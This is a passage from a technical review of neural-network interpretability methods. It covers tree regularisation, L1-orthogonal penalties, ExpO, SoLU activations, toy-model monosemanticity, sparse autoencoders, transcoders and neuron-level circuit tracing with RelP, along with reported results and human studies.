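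Wu and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For sepsis, tree regularisation beat L1 and L2 by 0.05 to 0.1 at average path lengths of 2 to 10. For predicting a dangerously low immune-cell count in HIV, the gain was 0.03 to 0.15 at path lengths of 10 to 15. For predicting whether patients would take medication as directed, it was 0.03 to 0.05 at path lengths of 19 to 25, and every method did poorly with shorter paths. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019), a longer account of the same work, gave the sepsis gain as 0.05 to 0.15 at path lengths of 20 to 30, so the exact figures are uncertain. The sepsis test set was also small, at 294 patients.

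These are gains at equal tree size, and the most accurate networks still needed long paths. To reach an AUC of 0.88 on ventilation, the network needed an average path of 60 questions, while a hybrid needed 28. The hybrid used a hidden Markov model, which is simpler and sorts each hour into one of a few states, and used the network to correct that model's errors.

Wu and colleagues report that the networks and their trees agreed on about 85 to 90% of test examples, although agreement on individual outcomes ranged from 81% to 93%. A sepsis specialist who examined the trees found the one for ventilation sensible because it relied on measures of breathing. The tree for death in hospital gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk of dying and some with organ failure a low one, which led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. Agreement was lowest for this outcome,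 at 81%, so some of these odd predictions may come from the tree and not the network.

### One tree for each kind of patient

For a complicated task, there may be no single tree that is small, accurate and close to the network. The 2019 version therefore divides the inputs into regions in advance and fits a separate tree in each. Doctors suggested the regions for the medical data. For sepsis these were three bands of an organ-failure score or five types of intensive-care unit, and for HIV they were four bands of immune-cell count. There is still only one network, and the penalty applies to whichever region currently has the longest average path:

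$$\Omega_{\text{regional}}(W)=\max_r\,\Omega_r(W)$$

Penalising the sum of the path lengths can oversimplify regions that are already simple. If two regions have average path lengths of 2 and 6, removing two questions from either lowers the sum equally, so training may give everyone in the first region the same answer. With the maximum, the first region adds nothing to the penalty until the second is equally simple. Training uses a smoother substitute for the maximum called sparsemax, which gives these two regions weights of 0 and 1. If their path lengths were 5.5 and 6, the weights would be 0.25 and 0.75.

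Wu and colleagues compared the penalties on an invented task with five adjoining regions, where the correct boundary shifts up or down between regions. They trained the network on only 250 points, 5% of which had the wrong label.

| Penalty | Test accuracy | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| L2 | 85.5% | 16.1 |
| One tree for all inputs | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Five trees, sum of path lengths | 91.7% | 10.1 |
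| Five trees, longest path only | 93.1% | 8.2 |

The regional penalties had an advantage here because they were given the correct divisions. On four public data sets, where a clustering program chose the regions, the regional penalty still gave feedforward networks the best accuracy at short path lengths. Under a very strong penalty, however, the networks did about as well as separate trees trained directly on the data, so there was little reason to use a network.

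Keeping several surrogates accurate was difficult, and training became reliable only after Wu and colleagues made three changes. They created extra examples by mixing recent sets of weights, which cut the surrogates' average squared error from 0.069 to 0.015. They also pruned redundant branches from the trees and made the tree-fitting program deterministic, so that the same network always produced the same tree.

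The regional version allowed higher accuracy with small trees, but it hardly changed how often the trees matched the network. For sepsis, average agreement across outcomes was 88.8% with a single tree and 90.0% with regional trees. For HIV, it was 89.7% with either.

### Decisions on which the tree and the network disagree

If a tree agrees with its network in 90% of cases, it can't be used to trace the other 10%, because its path ends in an answer that the network didn't give. A user can detect these cases by running both models, but still has no explanation for them. Even when the answers match, the network may have reached its answer by a completely different calculation. The penalty isn't based on neurons or connections, so the layers can stay as dense as before.

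Wu and colleagues reply that perfect agreement between the network and the tree would be undesirable. They want the network to behave simply wherever a simple rule works and to use its full flexibility on examples that a small tree would get wrong. They also found that regularised networks were more accurate than trees of the same path length trained directly on the data.

This is a reasonable defence of the network's accuracy, but it leaves some of the network's decisions untraceable. When the network and its tree disagree on a yes/no outcome, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on 10 cases in 100 and the network is right on seven of those, it gets four more cases right than the tree, entirely through decisions the tree can't explain. These are likely to be the difficult cases, for which a doctor would most want a reason. Tree regularisation is therefore better suited to checking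 a model's general behaviour than to justifying each decision. Layers that route inputs down a built-in tree avoid this problem because the branches are part of the network. Whether to accept a less accurate tree instead of the network is part of a wider dispute over accuracy and interpretability.

### Sparse and nearly perpendicular weights

The surrogate also made the method hard to use. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, got usable results from tree regularisation on only three of their eight data sets. On the others, they couldn't get the path length to fall as they strengthened the penalty. They proposed a penalty on the weights that needs neither a tree nor a surrogate during training:

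$$\Omega(W)=\lambda_1\sum_l\lVert W_l\rVert_1+\lambda_{\text{orth}}\sum_l\lVert W_l^{\top}W_l-I\rVert_1$$

Each column of $W_l$ holds the incoming weights of one neuron in layer $l$. The first term is the ordinary L1 penalty. The matrix $W_l^{\top}W_l$ contains the dot product of every pair of columns, and it equals the identity matrix $I$ when all columns have length 1 and are perpendicular (orthogonal). The second term measures how far $W_l^{\top}W_l$ is from $I$.

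Two neurons with two inputs are enough to show why the penalty needs both terms:

| Incoming weights of the two neurons | L1 term | Orthogonal term |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) | 2.8 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |

In the first row, each neuron depends on a single input, as a question in a tree does, but both neurons depend on the same input, so the second input is lost. In the second row, the neurons respond to different combinations of both inputs, so their boundaries are slanted and a tree has to approximate each one in steps. Only the last row has a low value for both terms, and a tree can match it with one question about each input. This reasoning is exact only for the first layer, because neurons in later layers take their inputs from other neurons.

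Trees matched the networks trained this way on 90 to 99% of test examples. This high agreement was partly due to easy data, since trees also matched unregularised networks on at least 93% of examples in five of the eight data sets. The clearest improvement was on hospital records of diabetes patients, where agreement rose from 81% to 92%. Training was also 30 to 70 times faster than with tree regularisation, a far larger gap than Wu and colleagues' timings suggest, although the two groups used different data and programs. On the two-input, curved-boundary problem from *Beyond Sparsity*, tree regularisation was still the only method that gave both high accuracy and short paths.

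Schaaf and colleagues also found that a tree can be too short. On a data set of edible and poisonous mushrooms, one setting of the penalty gave a tree that tested only whether the mushroom had no odour, with an AUC of 0.88. Another setting gave a tree with an average path length of 6.1 and an AUC of 0.97, and this tree showed which combinations of features mattered. The trees could also depend on the network's random starting weights. When Schaaf and colleagues trained ten networks on the diabetes records from different starting weights, with one setting of the penalty, all ten trees gave the same answer on only 59% of test examples. Each tree matched its own network on about 98%, so the networks must have differed. Wu and colleagues had reported more stable trees under a strong penalty, with seven of ten runs on a toy problem producing the same structure.

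### Explaining one prediction at a time

A trace doesn't have to cover the whole model. LIME, a popular tool for explaining single predictions, fits a linear formula to a model's behaviour near one input. The formula estimates how much the prediction would change if each feature rose slightly, but it can be badly wrong if the model curves sharply nearby. ExpO, a method from Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, trains the model to make such formulas more accurate. For each training input $x$, it samples $m$ nearby points $x'_j$, finds the linear formula $\beta_x$ that best fits the model's predictions $f(x'_j)$, and penalises the remaining error:

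$$R(f,x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(f(x'_j)-\beta_x^{\top}x'_j\right)^2$$

This penalty is differentiable, so ExpO needs no surrogate. Across seven data sets, it reduced the error of the explanations by at least about 25%, and often by more than half. The models' predictions became more accurate on three data sets and stayed about the same on the rest. For one house in a price data set, a variant that needs less computation and perturbs one feature at a time reduced the explanation's error from 1.15 to 0.02, and the number of features with a non-zero effect after rounding from eleven to seven.

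Plumb and colleagues compared explanations of an ExpO model and an ordinary one in a test with 60 online workers, leaving out six who had apparently clicked at random. The workers had to raise a predicted house price into a target range by changing one feature at a time, guided only by the explanations. They needed 8.00 changes on average with the ExpO model and 11.45 with the ordinary one. Twenty-eight workers said the ExpO model's explanations were more useful, 11 chose the ordinary model's and 15 had no preference.

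Tree regularisation trains a network to behave like a small decision tree, whereas ExpO favours smooth behaviour around each input. Plumb and colleagues found that small trees are hard for LIME to explain, because a tree's output jumps at each threshold and a linear formula fits a jump poorly. Explanations of a network trained with ExpO show which features matter near one input, but they contain no sequence of steps and may not hold for other inputs.

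### Can people follow shorter and sparser models?

Average path length is useful only if people find shorter paths easier. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested this with 1,000 online participants and analysed the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and a neural network with three neurons per hidden layer. The models had two to five inputs. Participants first worked out a model's answer for one set of inputs, filling in blanks for the arithmetic. They then gave the answer for a slightly changed set without redoing the calculation. Guessing would be right half the time on each task.

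| Model | First answer correct | Answer after the change correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

With the neural network, participants' performance on the second task was statistically indistinguishable from guessing, and some people spent over half an hour on the first. These results support the choice of trees as models people can follow, although more than a third of participants still made a mistake with them. Slack and colleagues also counted the elementary operations in each calculation. Accuracy clearly fell as the count rose for trees, but not for the other two models, whose counts varied less. In the paper's example, a tree path of 5 questions took 17 operations and a path of 10 took 32. At that rate, a path of 25 questions, which Wu and colleagues consider short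 enough to follow by hand, would take 77.

A shorter model may be easier to follow without leading to better decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and people either saw its formula or didn't. The two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same rounded predictions in nearly every case, so only the presentation differed. The two-feature formula was $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000.

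People who saw the short formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, behind even those who saw no formula, so showing the formula helped people guess only when it was short. But people who saw the short formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than those who had the hidden eight-feature model, even though the model was more accurate than the people were.

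The experimenters also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the two-feature formula valued at $1,516,000, far too much. In the first two experiments, people who could see a formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people who saw the formula from the odd layout. In the third experiment, people made their own estimate before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, the difference returned, except among people warned that the apartment was unusual.

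## An activation function that makes more neurons readable, 2022

Pruning left the neurons of large networks about as hard to interpret as before, and tree regularisation doesn't act on individual neurons. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried to make the neurons easier to understand. They changed the nonlinear function in a transformer's feedforward layers so that more neurons would each respond to a single recognisable concept.

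### Why feedforward layers were the obstacle

The team had already worked out how small transformers with attention but no feedforward layers compute their outputs, by rewriting each model in an equivalent form that doesn't refer to intermediate activations. This method doesn't work for feedforward layers because they contain a nonlinear function, so tracing a decision through one requires knowing what its activations mean. Elhage and colleagues compare the weights to a compiled program and the activations to its variables. A line that adds two variables explains little unless the reader knows what they represent. Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, and despite significant effort the team had made very little progress on the first feedforward layer of any model.

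Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to be easier to avoid during training than to untangle afterwards. They also suspected that many network designs perform about equally well but differ greatly in how easy they are to reverse engineer, so they looked for one that was easier. Unlike a penalty, a new activation function adds no competing term to the loss, although it can still restrict what the network learns. Performance mattered because large models already cost millions of dollars to train, and the researchers doubted that companies would spend millions more on an equally capable model that was easier to read.

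### Multiplying by a softmax

Many transformers use an activation function called GeLU, which is close to $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7x)$. The sigmoid is a fraction between 0 and 1 that rises with $x$, so a neuron with a large positive weighted sum passes on nearly all of it and a neuron with a large negative sum passes on almost nothing. Each neuron's fraction depends only on its own sum. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, replaces the sigmoid with a softmax, which computes the fractions for all the neurons in a layer together:

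$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \text{softmax}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The fractions add up to 1, so a neuron with a large sum reduces the share of all the others. The paper's examples use a layer of four neurons:

| Weighted sums | Fractions | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 0.48, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02 | 1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 |
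| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

Elhage and colleagues round the first two results to (2, 0, 2, 0) and (4, 0, 0, 0).

This gives a feature more effect on the layer's output if it has a neuron of its own. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have a length of 4, but the first keeps 95% of its length and the second shrinks to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of its length. In a wide layer, the sums have to be larger to produce this effect. With 999 other neurons at zero, a sum of 4 keeps only about 5% of its size, while a sum of 10 keeps 96%.

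Unlike TopK, SoLU doesn't set the smaller activations to exactly zero. It only makes them very small, and this difference turned out to matter.

### The performance penalty and its removal

Models that used SoLU on its own performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and the drop was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added layer normalisation directly after the activation function, hoping to make training more stable, and this restored the lost performance. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's activations, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift.

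They compared SoLU models that included this step with GeLU models at sizes from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters). Each SoLU model had the same loss as a GeLU model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size (1.01 times for the largest). SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions, with no consistent difference on the other tasks. Training slowed by less than 1%.

SoLU and GeLU models can compute differently even when they score equally on ordinary tasks. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) tested this by using a linear layer to join part of one small model to part of another. Joining a SoLU model to a GeLU model, in either order, raised the loss more than joining two GeLU models did.

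### A blinded test of 660 neurons

To test whether the neurons had become more readable, Elhage and colleagues picked 60 at random from a SoLU model and 60 from the matching GeLU model, at each of five model sizes. Three of the authors judged the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, the judge had one to two minutes to look for a pattern in about 20 passages of text that activated it strongly, with the relevant tokens highlighted. The judges counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

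In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of the GeLU neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons passed. In the 64-layer model the figures were 33% and 42%. Each group had 60 neurons, so the difference in the 64-layer model is about five neurons, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues didn't know why the benefit shrank. They suggested that neurons in larger models might represent more sophisticated concepts, which one or two minutes of inspection is less likely to reveal.

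They also tested 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra normalisation but not SoLU. This model scored about halfway between the other two 16-layer models, so SoLU may account for only part of the improvement.

The test measured how readable a neuron looks at its strongest activations, and judges had no systematic way to find cases where the neuron stayed inactive despite the proposed pattern being present. The authors later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about the measure. A neuron can respond to one concept when it is strongly active and to many others when it is weakly active, especially if the network's design favours clean strong activations.

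The readable neurons still helped with tracing. In a one-layer model, each neuron directly affects the scores for the next token, so multiplying its outgoing weights by the matrix that produces those scores shows which tokens it makes more likely. This calculation ignores complications from normalisation. One neuron was active on text in base64, a code that writes data as strings of letters and digits. Its weights raised the scores of tokens made of random mixed-case letters and lowered those of common English words, so the neuron's whole path from input to output was readable.

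In larger models, the researchers found neurons in early layers that each responded to the word "die" in only one language, either German, Dutch or Afrikaans. A neuron in the last layer was active on the token "st" and made "rag" more likely next, as in "stragglers". The researchers selected these examples and hadn't investigated most of them closely.

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) offers some outside support for changing the activation function. In that project, GPT-4 wrote descriptions of another model's neurons, and training models with different activation functions improved the descriptions' scores.

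### How normalisation can bring features back

The extra normalisation restored performance, but it may have done so by undoing part of what SoLU was for. Layer normalisation ignores the overall size of its input. Multiplying a list by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies both its deviations from the mean and its standard deviation by $\alpha$, so the two cancel:

$$\text{LN}(\alpha x) = \frac{\alpha x - \alpha\,\text{mean}(x)}{\alpha\,\text{std}(x)} = \text{LN}(x)$$

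The softmax divides every neuron's value by the same sum, $S = \sum_j e^{x_j}$. That makes $1/S$ a common factor, which the normalisation removes:

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}\!\left(\frac{x\,e^{x}}{S}\right) = \text{LN}(x\,e^{x})$$

The division by $S$ therefore does not affect the model's behaviour. It changes only the activations before the normalisation, which are the ones Elhage and colleagues examined. The factor $e^x$ remains, so large sums still count disproportionately more than small ones.

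Suppose a feature is spread over the middle two of four neurons. Weighted sums of (0, 4, 4, 0) give activations of about (0, 1.96, 1.96, 0), and sums of (0, 1, 1, 0) give about (0, 0.37, 0.37, 0). Normalisation turns both sets of activations into (−1, 1, 1, −1), before the learned scale and shift. The weaker activations look minor to someone inspecting the neurons, but they have the same effect on the rest of the network.

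If a feature with its own neuron is also present, as with sums of (6, 1, 1, 0), the first neuron dominates, and after normalisation the second and fourth neurons differ by about 0.003 instead of 2. Elhage and colleagues suggested that SoLU models therefore have two tiers of features: those with their own neurons, which dominate whenever they are present, and those spread over many neurons, which have a large effect only when none of the first kind is active.

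To test this, the team looked at examples from the whole range of activations, before and after normalisation. One author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially when the words described parts of the body. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after normalisation than before. The author knew which examples were which, so the sorting could have been biased, but the team thought the effect was too striking to dismiss. The recovery in performance is indirect evidence of the same thing, because it came with a step that lets spread-out features through.

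Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) ran a small independent test of this explanation, reported in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, and found no support for it. They searched a one-layer SoLU model for activations that were small before normalisation but important to the output, and found no distinct group of them. They did the work quickly at a hackathon, warned that it might contain errors, and regarded the question as unresolved.

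If the explanation is right, someone who traces a decision through a SoLU model's readable neurons could miss part of the computation without noticing. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this danger but still considered SoLU an improvement, because they could understand many more features than before. Barez and colleagues see the problem as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example with sparse weights, since constraining one part may only move superposition elsewhere. SoLU did not become standard, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) says that few transformers use it.

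### Monosemantic neurons in toy models

In language models nobody knows the true list of features, so researchers can't check directly whether a neuron responds to only one. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) avoided this problem by inventing the features. Their data had 512 features, each present in one example out of 64 with a random strength between 0 and 1, so about eight were present at a time. A fixed random matrix mixed them into 64 numbers, and a feedforward layer, usually with 1,024 ReLU neurons, was trained to recover the 512 strengths using squared error as the loss.

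The researchers activated each of the 512 features alone, then divided each neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses to all of them. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if this ratio was above 0.999.

The learning rate, the size of the steps that training takes, strongly affected the number of monosemantic neurons but not the final loss. Networks that fit the data equally well can therefore differ greatly in how readable they are. With the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. With low rates, many neurons responded to most of the features.

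The monosemantic neurons had negative biases. This makes sense because squeezing 512 features into 64 numbers makes the features overlap, so a neuron for one feature receives small false signals from others. A negative bias keeps the neuron inactive until its input is large enough that its feature is probably present.

Jermyn and colleagues used this finding to steer training. They started all the biases near −1, which left every neuron inactive with zero gradients, and then let the biases shrink slowly towards zero until neurons began to activate. They stopped the shrinking halfway through training. This produced highly monosemantic layers at every learning rate they tried. An L1 penalty on the activations did about as well at its best strength, but it harmed the fit when it was too strong and left more polysemantic neurons when it was too weak.

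What this cost in loss depended on the width of the layer:

| Neurons in the layer | Loss with negative starting biases, compared with ordinary ones |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | Indistinguishable |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Lower |

When there were more neurons than features, the readable solution was also the better one. But wide layers need more compute. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the compute by permanently removing a random set of connections, but even modest sparsity raised the loss so much that dense layers did better for the same compute.

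The remaining polysemantic neurons had a simple joint role. In the 1,024-neuron layers trained with negative starting biases, exactly 65 neurons had positive biases, one more than the number of inputs. Together they raised each output slightly, in proportion to the strength of its feature. This is encouraging for tracing because it means that neurons that are unreadable individually can still be understood as a group.

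On a harder task, in which the layer had to compute absolute values, the method worked reliably only when the biases shrank more slowly. When features became so common that about 128 were present at once, twice the number of inputs, almost no monosemantic neurons remained. Jermyn and colleagues also tried SoLU, but it behaved so differently that they stopped without clear results.

### Why one active neuron can still have several meanings

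Anthropic's researchers later tried much stronger activation sparsity in language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report that they even trained models with only one neuron active at a time. This rules out superposition, which requires several active neurons to tell features apart, but individual neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain this with an example. Suppose that a text can be in one of four equally common situations, A, B, C or D, each followed by a different token, and that the model has one neuron, which is either on or off. Language models are trained to minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model is certain in a quarter of cases and has to spread its guess over three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln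 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has two tokens to choose between and the loss is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the neuron with two meanings gives better predictions.

A model with a neuron for every situation would have zero loss, so this argument depends on the model having fewer neurons than features, as language models probably do. The toy models mostly had more neurons than features, and they were trained on squared error. Bricken and colleagues argued that readable and unreadable solutions can have the same loss under that measure. They concluded that changing the architecture could not make a language model fully monosemantic, and turned to sparse autoencoders, which they could train on the activations of a finished model.

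## Tracing networks trained without constraints, 2023 to 2026

Like Bricken and colleagues, many researchers from 2023 onwards decomposed trained models instead of changing how models are trained. This approach is attractive because it works on existing models without reducing their accuracy. The researcher trains a second, sparser network to describe the first, and the sparsity penalty applies only to the second.

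### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations $x$ of a layer's neurons and rebuilds them from a set of features, usually much larger than the set of neurons, of which only a few are active at once:

$$f=\text{ReLU}\left(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\right),\qquad \hat{x}=b_d+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is its direction, a list of how much the feature adds to each neuron. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus an L1 penalty:

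$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term is a squared error, so the argument that cross-entropy rewards units with several meanings doesn't carry over to the autoencoder.

Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on 8 billion sets of activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. In their main run the autoencoder had 4,096 features. One of them responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in this way. The feature's direction had sizeable entries for 27 neurons, and the neuron that tracked it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) pursued the same idea in parallel in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. According to Barez and colleagues,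 researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

The autoencoder replaces the activations $x$ with a reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and the difference $x-\hat{x}$ is error that the features don't capture. Suppose three neurons have activations of 3, 0 and 1 and outgoing weights of 2, 5 and −1, so the output is 5. If the autoencoder rebuilds the activations as 2.8, 0 and 0.9, the output becomes 4.7, and a trace through the features can't account for the missing 0.3. In Bricken and colleagues' main run, using the rebuilt activations increased the model's loss by 21% of the increase from deleting the layer. With 131,072 features, the figure fell to 5.5%.

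Increasing the number of features in an autoencoder also changed which features it learned. An autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64 code, the version with 4,096 had three, and a larger one had many more. The units of the explanation therefore depend partly on a number the researcher picks.

### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network but not how a layer turns one set of features into the next. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that helps activate a later feature on one prompt. The effect passes through many nonlinear neurons, so its strength varies with the input, and a single prompt doesn't show whether Polish surnames always activate the later feature or whether English ones would too.

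A transcoder replaces the whole feedforward layer. It takes the layer's input $x$ and learns to produce the layer's output:

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \text{TC}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\text{loss}=\lVert\text{Feedforward}(x)-\text{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The researcher trains a second feedforward layer to serve as a readable copy of the original. The second layer is much wider and has an L1 penalty on its activations. Training it does not change the original model.

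With transcoders in place, an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is the earlier feature's activation times a fixed number. That number is the dot product of the earlier feature's outgoing weights with the later feature's incoming weights. If the activation is 3 and the fixed number is 0.5, the contribution is 1.5. Only the activation changes with the prompt, so the fixed number gives the researcher part of a global explanation as well as a local one.

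Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an autoencoder, without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. The transcoder's error is the difference between its output and the layer's, and replacing the layer with the transcoder passes that error on to every later layer. Even a small error doesn't guarantee that the transcoder computes its output in the same way as the layer. Checking a transcoder or autoencoder properly requires a model whose neurons already have known meanings.

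### Going back to the neurons

Both tools rest on the belief that ordinary neurons are a poor basis for tracing. Arora and colleagues challenged this belief in January 2026, in work later presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They found that circuits of ordinary neurons could be as small and as faithful as circuits of autoencoder features if researchers changed the search method in two ways.

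The first change Arora and colleagues made was to measure activations just before the layer's second weight matrix. Earlier comparisons had used the matrix's outputs, each of which mixes every neuron in the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model they mainly studied, the matrix spreads each neuron's activation over 4,096 outputs, so one important neuron can look like thousands of slightly important outputs.

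They tested this on unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", scoring how strongly the model preferred "have" to "has". They ranked the units by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-ranked and set the rest to their average values. They then measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of layer outputs. Autoencoder features still did somewhat better than neurons until the second change, a better way of estimating each unit's effect.

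### RelP, step by step

The direct way to measure a neuron's effect is to replace its activation and run the model again, but this is impractical for every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 at each token position. A faster method estimates the effect by multiplying the change in a neuron's activation by the slope of the output with respect to that neuron. One backward pass gives all the slopes. But a slope describes only the effect of tiny changes. If a neuron's effect has levelled off, its slope is near zero even though removing the neuron would change the output. Integrated gradients, the usual remedy, averages the slope over several points between two inputs. Arora and colleagues used ten points, which took ten backward passes, and the estimates can still be noisy.

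RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, and Arora's team developed it at about the same time. For a model like Llama it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt as usual and store the intermediate values.
2. Treat three things as constants, fixed at their values on this prompt: the number that normalisation divides by, the attention weights (how much each token draws on the others), and the sigmoid factor in the activation function.
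3. Work backwards from the output score to get the slopes of this simplified model. Where two varying quantities multiply each other, as in Llama's gated feedforward layers, halve the slope.
4. Multiply each neuron's slope by its activation, or by the difference between its activations on two paired prompts.

The halving corrects a double count. Suppose an input $x=1$ reaches a gated neuron through weights of 2 and 3. The neuron multiplies the two weighted inputs by each other and by a sigmoid factor of 0.88, so its activation is $0.88\times 2x\times 3x=5.28x^2$, or 5.28. The slope at $x=1$ is 10.56, so slope times input is twice the activation. Without the correction, the credit would double at each gated layer, and a path through ten of them would receive 1,024 times the correct credit.

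Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared these estimates with the effects of actually replacing activations, on 100 pairs of sentences about who gave something to whom. For the feedforward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP's estimates and 0.006 for those from ordinary slopes. Because RelP holds the attention weights constant, it assigns no effect to a neuron that influences the answer only by changing those weights.

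With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement, which closed the gap with autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues also compared neurons with autoencoder features on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using integrated gradients, and again found neurons competitive. In one of the Llama circuits, the neurons could be partly understood as a sequence. At the subject, neurons in the middle layers tended to respond to whether the noun was plural, and at the last word before the verb, neurons in very late layers pushed the output towards a singular or plural verb.

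### From Dallas to Austin

The second test was the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which takes two steps to answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic had used transcoders that span several layers to trace how their model answered it, and found that the model first recalled Texas and then its capital. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

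They kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five likeliest next tokens, except for 12 that they excluded by hand, which left 257. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful automated descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched the categories from the earlier study, which used a different model and different units.

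To check the labels, they multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", five of the six, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the label. Suppressing "Texas", for example, made the model name the capital of another state. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

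This interventional evidence is stronger than the descriptions alone. But it comes from 23 neurons that people chose because they looked meaningful, so it supports much weaker conclusions about the other 234.

### Are constraints still needed?

These results weaken one argument for constraints, which is that ordinary training spreads each computation over too many neurons to follow. Gao and colleagues object that circuits found by decomposing a model after training may partly reflect the researcher's chosen abstractions. Tracing neurons avoids this objection because they are the model's own units, and it introduces no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated layers and mixture-of-experts layers may already be pushing models towards sparser computation.

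The circuits are still hard to read. Two hundred neurons is a short list, but each takes input from the whole residual stream. When Arora and colleagues traced the connections among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. Weight sparsity targets these connections directly. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Each neuron circuit is specific to one task or prompt, so a new question requires a new trace. Its scores also depend on ablation, which can mislead.

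The automated descriptions of neurons can also mislead. For one layer-19 neuron in the agreement circuit, the description of its negative activations began "direct references to objects or concepts". Arora and colleagues read the examples themselves and found that these activations occurred on plural subjects in English. Someone relying on the description would have missed the neuron's connection with the task.

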